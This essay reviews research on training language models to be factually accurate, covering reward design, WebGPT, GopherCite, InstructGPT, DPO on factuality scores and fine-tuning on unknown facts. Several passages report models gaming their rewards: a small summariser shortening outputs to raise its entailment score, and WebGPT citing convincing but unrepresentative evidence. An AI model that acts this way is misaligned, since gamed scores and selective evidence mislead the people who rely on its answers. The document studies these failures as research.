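Zhang and colleagues trained the model with self-critical training, which Pasunuru and Bansal had also used. For each report, the model writes one summary by sampling tokens from its probabilities and another by always taking the most probable token. The program scores both, and the difference sets the direction and size of the update. If the sampled summary scores 0.9 and the other 0.6, training raises the probability of every token in the sampled summary with a weight of 0.3. If the scores are reversed, it lowers those probabilities with the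 same weight. The second summary's score has the same role as the group's average score in GRPO. The full reward was a weighted sum of ROUGE-L and the fact score, and they kept the usual imitation loss to keep the summaries readable.

These are the results on reports from Stanford's hospital:

| Training | ROUGE-L | Factual F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 46.6 | 55.9 |
| With ROUGE reward | 49.5 | 63.2 |
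| With fact reward | 48.0 | 65.9 |
| With both | 49.3 | 64.5 |

Reports from a Rhode Island hospital showed the same pattern. To the researchers' surprise, training with the ROUGE reward alone produced 7.3 of the 10 points gained with the fact reward. One likely reason is that the imitation model's summaries had contained too little information. The model wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its summaries, compared with 17% for radiologists, and training with both rewards reduced this to 24%. Each reward penalises this stock phrase when the radiologist's summary contains real findings.

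Two board-certified radiologists then ranked summaries of 50 Stanford reports without knowing who or what had written them. They judged the model trained with both rewards more correct and complete than the imitation model in 31% of comparisons and less so in 14%, with the rest tied. They found it more fluent in 7% and less fluent in 33%. Compared with summaries written by radiologists, they rated its summaries more correct in 23% of comparisons and less correct in 28%, a difference that could easily be chance with only 50 reports.

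The method needs a reference summary and a fixed list of facts, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how to extend it to open subjects. It also checks only whether each observation is present or absent, so it would miss a wrong adjective, such as "large" for a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Delbrouck and colleagues addressed this gap in 2022 with a reward based on RadGraph, a collection of X-ray reports in which annotators had marked observations, body parts and the relations between them. A model trained on RadGraph turns a report into a graph that records, for example, that "small" modifies "effusion". The reward measures how much the generated report's graph overlaps with the graph of the radiologist's report. This captures more than a checklist, but it still needs a radiologist's report for every training example.

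### Checking against the article itself

Many reference summaries are not faithful to their articles. XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC news articles, uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary and the rest as the source. The opening sentence often contains details that the rest of the article lacks, and Maynez and colleagues found that only about 20% of these summaries follow from the source. A model trained to imitate them learns to add details that are not in the source.

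Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, removed the reference from the reward. Their classifier, with 11 billion parameters, read the whole article and estimated the probability that it entailed the summary. Starting from a summariser that had learned by imitation, they gave each token this reward:

r = (1 − α) · r_entail + α · log( π₀ / π )

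Here r_entail is the logarithm of the entailment probability at the last token of the summary and zero at every other token. The second term is a KL penalty, where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the starting model and the policy give to the token. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms.

Dividing the formula by 1 − α gives the standard objective with β = α / (1 − α). Because the reward is a logarithm, the exact solution multiplies each summary's starting probability by its entailment probability raised to the power (1 − α) / α, and then rescales. The power is 9 when α is 0.1 and 4 when α is 0.2. Relative to a summary with an entailment probability of 100%, one with an entailment probability of 50% therefore becomes 512 times less likely in the first case, but only 16 times less likely in the second.

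Roit and colleagues trained one policy at each setting. They also sampled more conservatively from the policy with the heavier penalty, so the two differ in more than α. For comparison, they used the same classifier in two methods without reinforcement learning. One removed unfaithful summaries from the training data, and the other labelled each training example as faithful or unfaithful and then requested faithful summaries from the trained model.

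| Method | Entailed, according to the classifier | ROUGE-1 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.9% | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Imitation, filtered data | 74.5% | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Imitation, labelled data | 71.6% | 45.2 | 20.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 41.8 | 17.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 44.8 | 20.1 |

The classifier also supplied the reward, so its scores probably overstate how well the trained policies did. A separate metric based on question answering also rose, from 41.1 to 54.8 with the lighter penalty. The lower ROUGE scores are weak evidence against the policy because ROUGE compares its output with reference summaries that are often unfaithful.

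In a stricter test, three people answered yes-or-no questions about each of 100 summaries and were told to answer "no" for any slight fault. In this table, "attribution" means that the article supports the summary.

| Share of "yes" ratings | Imitation | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | BBC reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% | 23.6% |
| Salience | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% | 62.6% |
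| Conciseness | 35.0% | 61.0% | 45.3% | 30.3% |

Attribution doubled but was still far below the classifier's 94.7%. Roit and colleagues looked at the 39 of the best policy's summaries that most raters had marked as unsupported. In 28 of them, the fault was a small addition, such as a name, number or job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. The classifier had rated most of these summaries as supported, possibly because it used information from its training as well as the article. Training on the reward could not remove errors that the classifier did not detect.

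### Copying the source and dropping details

Maynez and colleagues had already noticed that a sentence copied from the article passes an entailment classifier, so using the classifier as a reward risked teaching summarisers to copy. This was an early form of the precision problem, because copying avoids errors without summarising the article.

Pasunuru and Bansal's reward compared the summary with the reference and not the article, so it gave the model less reason to copy. The model still copied heavily, and only about 10% of its four-word sequences were new, slightly more than before the entailment reward was added. Roit and colleagues' reward compared the summary with the article, which made copying a greater risk. With the lighter penalty, the share of summary words that also appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%. But a measure close to the average length of copied passages rose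 only from 0.79 to 0.98, well below the 1.42 of FactPegasus, a summariser designed for faithfulness without reinforcement learning. Most of the extra overlap therefore came from using the article's vocabulary, and the KL penalty probably limited copying by keeping the policy close to a model that paraphrased.

The policy did leave out details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases from the run with the heavier penalty in which the classifier's label for a summary had changed during training, usually from unfaithful to faithful. In 27 cases the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader. For example, astronauts who had "landed in Florida" became astronauts who had "returned to Earth". Another summary still mentioned that two people had been arrested, but not that they were suspected of manslaughter.

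Raters still preferred the shorter summaries, for reasons particular to the task. The starting model had learned from the BBC's opening sentences to add details that the article did not support, so many of the details missing from the shorter summaries were unsupported. The main event and the people involved usually stayed the same, and a one-sentence summary needs little else. The strict instructions may also have helped, if raters marked an invented detail as a fault in salience or conciseness as well as attribution. These reasons do not apply to long answers to open questions, where users often want the details.

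In summarisation, a 220-million-parameter model raised its entailment score by writing summaries half as long as the references, which Roit and colleagues describe as hacking the reward. The two larger models, of 770 million and 11 billion parameters, changed their average length only slightly with the heavier penalty.

Roit and colleagues also compared their method with a summariser that OpenAI had trained in 2020 on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The classifier rated 99.4% of Roit and colleagues' summaries as faithful on this task, compared with 94.6% of OpenAI's and 94.1% of those from a model trained by imitation alone. OpenAI's summaries were also longer, at 37 words on average against 27. The classifier's ratings favour the model trained with it, but the result suggests that training on people's choices had rewarded fuller summaries without making them much more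 faithful. OpenAI trained its early assistants with the same method as its summariser.

### WebGPT: answers with references

An assistant that answers open questions has no source document, so a rater has to know the answer already or look it up. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) reduced that work by making the model collect its own evidence. They gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser with commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll and save quotations. The model then wrote an answer from its saved quotations and cited them.

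Training began with about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the same browser to answer questions, mostly from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum for simple explanations. GPT-3 learned to imitate their commands and answers. People then compared pairs of answers about 21,500 times, and Nakano and colleagues used around 16,000 of these comparisons to fit a reward model.

WebGPT tested two ways of using the reward model. One was reinforcement learning with PPO and a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers to a question, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Raters preferred the PPO version to the imitation model 58% of the time, and the best of 64 answers 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little. PPO makes a model's answers less varied, which gives best-of-n sampling less to choose from, and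 it may also exploit errors in the reward model more readily. The final model therefore used no reinforcement learning. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. Both figures were higher than GPT-3's with either of two prompts. The improvement did not come from silence. With a prompt that encouraged caution, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, while WebGPT almost always attempted an answer. (Some of its true but uninformative answers were an accident. Nakano and colleagues cut the answers to 50 tokens and removed unfinished sentences, which left about 3% of them empty.)

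The raters who compared answers for training judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. Nakano and colleagues considered independent research too difficult and subjective, so they did not ask raters to check whether the claims were true. Raters assessed the sources, could mark individual claims as supported or unsupported, and then gave an overall verdict in which unsupported information was meant to count most. A comparison took about ten minutes, and two raters agreed 73% of the time. The reward model was trained only on the overall verdict of better, worse or equal. An answer could therefore lose because of one invented claim or because it was hard to follow, and the training data did not include the reason.

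Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 on the ELI5 questions, but they did not test this directly because raters struggled to spot subtle hallucinations. WebGPT's remaining errors were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

Because raters judged an answer by the evidence cited with it, training also rewarded evidence that they would find convincing, whether or not it was representative. WebGPT tended to accept the assumptions in a question and find support for them. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it replied that thought can make a wish come true, and cited an unreliable source. Nakano and colleagues warned that citations make such answers look more authoritative. They suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

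### GopherCite: verified quotes and declining to answer

A few months later, researchers at DeepMind built a similar system called GopherCite, which they described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). It used a 280-billion-parameter language model to write a short answer followed by a quotation from a page found by Google Search. While the model wrote the quotation, the software allowed only tokens that continued an exact passage from the source. This made an invented quotation impossible, so raters only had to decide whether the quotation supported the answer.

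Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quoted evidence showed that the whole answer was true. They also chose the answer they preferred from each pair. A reward model was then trained on about 33,000 rated pairs. Both the raters and the reward model were given the quotation without the rest of the page, so a contradiction in the source's next paragraph could not affect the ratings or the model's scores.

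The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. The short questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, and the requests for explanations came from ELI5.

| Method | Short factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
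| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short) or 16 (explanations) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Reinforcement learning improved single answers by about ten points in both columns. Its effect on best-of-n sampling is less clear because each figure comes from only 115 or 121 questions and has a margin of error of six to eight points. For the short questions, answers and evidence chosen by human annotators scored 83.5%.

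GopherCite also replied "I don't know" when the reward model's score for its chosen answer fell below a threshold. When the threshold was set so that the system attempted 70% of the questions, the share of its answers that were good rose to about 90% for short questions and 80% for explanations. The policy itself did not learn to abstain, and an operator could change the threshold without retraining.

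When GopherCite declines some questions, a higher percentage of its answers are good, but it gives fewer good answers overall. If it answers every short question, 80% of its answers are good and 20% are bad. If it attempts 70% of them and 90% of those answers are good, then 63% of all the questions get a good answer, 7% get a bad one and 30% get none. Declining therefore prevents 13 bad answers per hundred questions but loses 17 good ones. The tradeoff is better for explanations, where declining prevents 19 bad answers and loses 11 good ones. Whether declining is worthwhile in either case depends on how much harm a bad answer does.

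Menick and colleagues showed with their own system, GopherCite, that a supporting quotation does not make a claim true. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful. The original model, without search or quotations, was truthful on 31.0%. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and cited the plot of *Fahrenheit 451*.

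Menick and colleagues blamed this partly on instructions and training data that had not covered satire, slogans and fiction. Raters' comments showed that they knew such claims were not literally true. The requirement to quote was a deeper problem. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the true answer was harder to support with a quote than the false one. Some true claims have no concise source. For example, to support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to list every president's occupations.

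WebGPT did much better on the same test. Nakano and colleagues attributed its advantage over GPT-3 to reliable sources, which both Bing's filtering and their instructions to raters favoured. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned. WebGPT could also search repeatedly and combine several sources, while GopherCite was limited to one search and one quotation. The two projects used different models and raters, so the effect of each difference cannot be isolated.

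### InstructGPT: fewer inventions, but not the fewest

OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions of all kinds, with accuracy as one aim among several. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked sets of four to nine responses from the models (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). OpenAI followed the usual RLHF sequence, first training the models to imitate the examples and then training them with PPO. It announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) that InstructGPT models had become the default in its service for developers.

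The contractors recorded hallucinations only on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, where the response should contain nothing that is not in the prompt. On these tasks raters could check every claim by reading the prompt. For claims about the wider world, Ouyang and colleagues relied on TruthfulQA. OpenAI published these results for all three stages, combined across model sizes:

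| Measure | GPT-3 | After imitation | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The paper, published in March, reports a hallucination rate of 21% for InstructGPT, about half of GPT-3's. The paper's summary of its findings includes this comparison but omits the imitation stage, in which the model learned to imitate contractors' examples. That stage had already removed most of the hallucinations, and reinforcement learning then more than doubled the rate. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, imitation did not help, and reinforcement learning doubled the score.

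The contractors' instructions may explain part of the increase in hallucinations. Contractors were told to prioritize helpfulness to the user when ranking responses for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned from rankings in which a fuller response could rank above a more careful one. Response length may also have contributed. In separate tests for toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the imitation model was writing very short or degenerate responses, and a short response has fewer places to make something up. They did not report hallucination rates at equal length, so it is unclear whether the imitation model hallucinated less because it was more accurate or because it said less.

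The rankings also taught the model to hedge. The instructions encouraged contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to reward it too broadly. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed the unknown factors before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. It could also hedge too little. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, attributed some of them to experts, and only then added that no hard scientific evidence supported them.

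## Can a model become more accurate by learning from pairs of its own answers?

InstructGPT's contractors judged responses on overall quality, so an accurate response could rank below a more helpful one. In 2023, Tian and colleagues ranked a model's answers on accuracy alone, using automatic scores such as FActScore, and trained the model on the ranked pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). Several projects in 2024 tested where this approach worked and where it failed.

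### Ranking answers automatically

The method has five steps, and none of them needs a human label:

1. A language model writes several different answers to each prompt. Tian and colleagues collected 10 short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and six answers to each of 900 medical questions.
2. GPT-3.5 breaks each answer into atomic claims.
3. An automatic check scores every claim, and the answer's score is the average.
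4. Every two answers to the same prompt form a pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so 296 people yield up to 13,320 pairs before ties drop out.
5. The model being trained learns to imitate all the sampled answers, good and bad, and then trains on the pairs with DPO.

Tian and colleagues scored claims in two ways. One was FActScore, with Wikipedia as the source. The other used no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1 7B answered it 20 times, and a program grouped answers that used the same words. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group, so a claim scored 0.9 if 18 of the 20 answers agreed. GPT-3.5 had to write specific questions, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could split the answers between "cello" and "basketball", which would lower the score even if the model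 consistently answered "cello" when asked about his instrument.

This second score relies on earlier findings that large language models are well calibrated, meaning the answers they give more consistently are more often right. It cannot detect a misconception the model repeats every time. It also never compares the most common answer with the claim. If a biography puts Ma's birth in Beijing and the model answers "Paris" 18 times out of 20, the false claim still scores 0.9. The score measures how consistently the model answers questions about the subject of each claim, so a response can score well by keeping to subjects on which the model is consistent.

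A simpler way of matching the 20 answers worked better. In a test with 12 samples per question, biographies were 84.0% correct when the program compared words and 79.4% correct when GPT-3.5 judged whether two answers meant the same thing. Tian and colleagues suspected that word matching makes errors consistently in one direction, while GPT-3.5 makes them in both directions. A consistent error matters less for ranking because it affects both answers in a pair.

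### Fewer errors, and sometimes more facts

The table gives the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer for versions of Llama-2 7B. Llama-2-Chat is the version Meta trained on human preferences.

| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Pairs scored with Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
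| Pairs scored by self-confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

When answers were scored against Wikipedia, biographies gained about five correct claims and lost three wrong ones, so precision rose from 70% to 90% without a drop in the total number of claims. Scoring by the model's own confidence removed as many errors, but also removed about one correct claim per biography. This method was less reliable outside biographies. On medical questions, it raised the older Llama-1's correct claims from 10.8 to 12.3 and its wrong ones from 6.3 to 6.9, which left precision almost unchanged.

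Tian and colleagues also applied the method to Llama-2-Chat. Training with answers scored against Wikipedia cut the average number of errors per biography from 6.4 to 4.1 and slightly raised the number of correct claims, but the model's medical answers barely changed. The Llama-2 models learned from answers sampled from Llama-1, a closely related model, rather than from their own.

FActScore had both ranked the training pairs and graded the results, so the trained model might have learned to exploit FActScore's mistakes. To test this, Tian and colleagues hired people online to check answers from the Llama-1 models against Wikipedia articles.

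| Share of claims correct | Imitation only | Pairs scored with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, according to people | 58.2% | 84.6% |
| Biographies, according to FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% |
| Medical answers, according to people | 66.2% | 83.8% |
| Medical answers, according to FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% |

On biographies, FActScore's scores were about eight points too high both before and after training, so the gain it measured was about right. On medical answers, it measured a gain of 27 points, but human checkers found a gain of only 18. They did not check the models trained on self-confidence.

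The answers also became simpler and more direct, with fewer casual phrases and less storytelling. One pair of biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-trained model less conversational than the imitation model on 77.5% of 40 prompts for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2. The ranking did not reward a readable order, so a list of true statements could rank above a well-told biography with one wrong date.

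### When truer training text backfires

A model that can look things up while it writes will produce more accurate biographies, so using these as the preferred answers seems better than training on a model's own flawed ones. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tried this with Llama-2 7B, using biographies of 500 people for training and 183 others for testing. The models in the last four rows of the table had no search tool when tested.

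| Model | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Original model with retrieval | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Imitating its own answers | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitating retrieval-aided answers | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own answers, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring retrieval-aided answers to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

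Answers written with retrieved documents were much more accurate than the model's own, but training the model to prefer them lowered its FActScore from 39.1% to 23.5%. The trained model wrote about 48 claims per biography instead of 36, and the whole increase came from errors. It had learned to write in as much detail as a model that has documents, but without them it invented details.

Ranking the model's own answers added only four points to the imitation model's score, compared with nineteen in Tian and colleagues' biographies. This may be partly because Tian and colleagues used well-known people, while Lin and colleagues' test included obscure ones. A 7-billion-parameter model gives few correct answers about obscure people, so there are few to rank above the wrong ones.

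### Training on unknown facts

Researchers predicted this kind of failure before anyone measured it. Leo Gao argued in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) that imitation causes trouble when the human demonstrator knows more than the model. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman developed the argument in a public lecture in April 2023, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. Goldberg raised a similar concern the same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

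According to The Decoder's report of the lecture, Schulman described a pretrained model as holding a store of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it how to use them. Suppose a training example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer, *Solo*. If the model already has that fact, it learns to state facts it has, but otherwise it learns to produce a film title even when it lacks the fact. The training answer is correct in both cases, and the person who wrote it cannot tell which the model will learn. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model imitates the answers of a larger one.

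Schulman proposed a solution with two parts. Imitation can teach a model how to express doubt or challenge a false premise, but not when to do so, because that depends on what that particular model has learned. Reinforcement learning can teach it when, because it scores the model's own attempts. Schulman also recognized that OpenAI's existing rewards were not enough, because rankings do not measure how much more accurate the preferred answer is, and the people ranking answers often lack the information to check a claim.

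Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the prediction on PaLM 2, a Google model. They asked it simple questions about places, people and books, prompting it in ten different ways and sampling repeatedly each time. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer, which happened for about 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training set.

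The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Stopping training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, left most of the unknown facts unlearned and did little harm. Damage appeared when training continued for 50 passes, by which time the model had memorised everything. In the extreme case of a training set made up entirely of unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the original model had always answered correctly was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% at the end. A simple formula fitted the results well:

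test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ size of training set) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ size of training set)

Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from training. For example, memorising where unfamiliar places are located made the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to answer without knowledge.

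They also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the facts were unknown, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 43.0% right at the best stopping point and 38.8% after full training. The model trained on the relabelled data answered 58.7% of the questions at the best stopping point and 55.6% after full training, and got 61.8% of those right both times. Relabelling prevented the decline in accuracy on the questions answered and removed most of the wrong answers, but it also reduced right answers to about 36% of all questions at the best stopping point.

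### Guessing or forgetting?

A later experiment complicates this explanation. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect on Qwen and Llama models, then asked whether the models had learned to guess or had lost facts they once knew. They taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had plausible names spliced from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes for names. The model was learning to state facts it had not known in both cases, so a general habit of guessing should have developed equally.

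When the model learned 10,000 invented places, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 10.3 percentage points if the invented places had plausible names and by 2.1 points if they had codes for names. With a million invented places, accuracy fell by 39 points for plausible names and by at most 4 for codes. Names that were part plausible and part code fell in between. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that new facts interfere with old ones stored in a similar form. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece.

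To reduce this loss of accuracy, they first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy. During the rest of training, a penalty similar to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning kept the model's predictions close to the copy's. The loss of accuracy on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts. Updating only the attention layers also worked for cases where new facts are unwanted. With this method, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts and still answered 93% of the held-out questions correctly.

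These results weaken the case that the errors Gekhman and colleagues measured came from a learned habit of guessing. They are weaker evidence about questions a model could never answer, because every test question concerned a fact the model had known. Forgetting also doesn't explain the results of Lin and colleagues' pilot well. If the model had mainly forgotten facts, correct claims should have turned into wrong ones, but DPO on retrieval-aided answers removed only about one correct claim per biography and added eleven wrong ones. Most of the new errors were extra claims, as expected if the model had learned to give more detail than it knew.

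### Copying the unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what models do when they lack the answer. They hypothesized that training a model on questions it cannot answer teaches it the best blind guess across all such questions, and that the model gives this guess when it is later asked another unfamiliar question.

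Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on multiple-choice questions arranged so that the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The model still favoured the correct answer on familiar test questions, but as questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. In another test, they labelled unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions instead, whether the model gave that reply did not depend on what it knew.

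Reinforcement learning behaved in the same way, with the reward determining the best response when the model didn't know the answer. In one run, a correct answer scored +2, and a wrong answer or an abstention scored -3, so guessing was never worse than abstaining, and the model guessed. When abstaining scored 0, guessing had a higher expected reward only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions.

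This matters for training because a reward model is itself a fine-tuned language model, and it has to score claims about unfamiliar subjects. Kang and colleagues showed that these scores are also guesses. If all the unfamiliar answers in the reward model's training data were correct, it gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, and if they were all wrong, it gave low scores. High guesses do more harm because they reward the policy for inventing details that the reward model cannot check.

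Training a reward model on answers written by a stronger model is common and can lead to this mistake. Those answers contain many true claims that are unfamiliar to the smaller reward model, so it learns that unfamiliar claims tend to be true. Kang and colleagues instead trained the reward model on answers sampled from the same pretrained model it was built from. Where that model lacks knowledge, its answers are mostly false, so the reward model learns to give low scores to unfamiliar claims. They call this a conservative reward model.

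They compared it with a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers. FActScore labelled both sets of answers, with +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. They then used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train Llama-2 7B on each reward model's scores.

| Share of claims that were true | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47% | 45% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
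| Conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The conservative version produced about as many true claims as the other reward model and far fewer false ones. It gave less detail on obscure subjects. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television programme, the imitation model invented a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The conservatively trained model described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets, and only "short films" was wrong. Kang and colleagues trained and tested on one kind of task at a time, so the experiment does not show whether this behaviour carries over to a general assistant.

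### FLAME's recipe for a general assistant

Training an assistant to avoid false statements could make it worse at other tasks, such as writing stories and solving equations. Lin and colleagues therefore added training for accuracy to a standard training process for Llama-2 70B. The baseline process first trained the model to imitate human answers to 3,200 instructions. It then sampled the model's answers to another 20,000 instructions, rated how well each answer followed its instruction, and used DPO to train the model on the resulting pairs.

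FLAME changes both stages. The model first separates instructions that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig going to the moon. For factual instructions, FLAME replaces the human answer with ten answers from the pretrained model, which is given five similar instructions with human answers to show the form. The resulting training examples have the style of an assistant but should contain little information that is new to the model.

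In the DPO stage, FLAME keeps the pairs chosen for following instructions and adds a second set for factual instructions. A checker with access to retrieved documents computes the share of correct claims in each sampled answer, and FLAME pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. It discards a pair if the two answers' scores for following the instruction differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale. This keeps training from favouring an accurate answer that ignores the request, or penalising a helpful one for a few errors.

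The win rates below are against the baseline after both stages. The last column covers the FAVA queries.

| Llama-2 70B | Win rate | Biographies: FActScore | Correct / wrong claims | FAVA: FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human answers | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 54.4% |
| Baseline: plus instruction-following pairs | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 52.9% |
| Imitation plus accuracy pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 57.9% |
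| FLAME | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 58.9% |

Training for helpfulness added eight wrong claims per biography and fewer than four correct ones. Training on accuracy pairs alone, which Lin and colleagues compare to Tian and colleagues' method, reversed this, but the win rate was only 40.8%. FLAME was about as helpful as the baseline and had 6.5 fewer wrong claims per biography and slightly more correct ones. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the baseline wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while FLAME wrote a shorter one. Both wrote at length about Ji Sung, a better-known actor.

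Even so, FLAME's biographies contained more wrong claims than correct ones. The pretrained model, given five example biographies and no fine-tuning, scored higher (53.1%) than any of the trained assistants, but it made only 15.3 correct claims to FLAME's 25.9. FLAME reduced the errors that assistant training introduces but did not eliminate them.

Lin and colleagues found that they had to sort the instructions and use accuracy pairs only for those that call for facts. When they added accuracy pairs for every instruction, including requests for stories, FActScore rose by about two points but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. They also tried skipping sentences that contain nothing to check, such as "Of course.", but the model misjudged which sentences to skip, and wrong claims rose from 30.3 to 36.8 per biography.

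### Weak transfer to new kinds of question

Tian and colleagues trained and tested their models on biographies. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined whether training on biographies also improves accuracy on other kinds of questions. They ranked biographies by FActScore to make about 2,700 pairs for each of two chat models, then trained the models with DPO and four related methods. They tested the models on biographies, open-ended questions from FAVA, short factual questions, and questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize).

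The table gives the DPO results, measured by FActScore for the long answers and by accuracy for the others. The "DPO+" columns show the results with a remedy Yuan and colleagues proposed.

| | Llama-2: before | DPO | DPO+ | Llama-3: before | DPO | DPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 91.9 | 90.7 |
| FAVA | 60.4 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 69.1 | 72.3 | 69.5 |
| False premises | 23.0 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 82.9 | 56.0 | 67.3 |
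| Short questions | 68.1 | 65.1 | 69.6 | 74.3 | 70.2 | 77.3 |

Scores rose by more than five points on biographies and by two or three points on other long answers. Short answers got worse for both Llama-2 and Llama-3. On questions with false premises, Llama-3 lost 27 points, while Llama-2 gained 13 from a much lower starting score.

Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations. Training might barely have changed the models' behaviour on new questions, which they call under-alignment, or it might have taught an irrelevant habit, such as vagueness, which they call over-alignment. To decide, they compared the trained Llama-2 with the original, token by token, and counted how often the trained model chose a token that was not the original's top choice. This happened about three times as often in biographies as in FAVA answers, so they settled on under-alignment.

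That explains the small gain on FAVA. It does not explain Llama-3's 27-point drop on questions with false premises, because a model whose behaviour had hardly changed could not lose that much. Biography training may have taught Llama-3 to answer in confident, factual prose when it should have questioned the premise. The token comparison did not include Llama-3 or false-premise questions.

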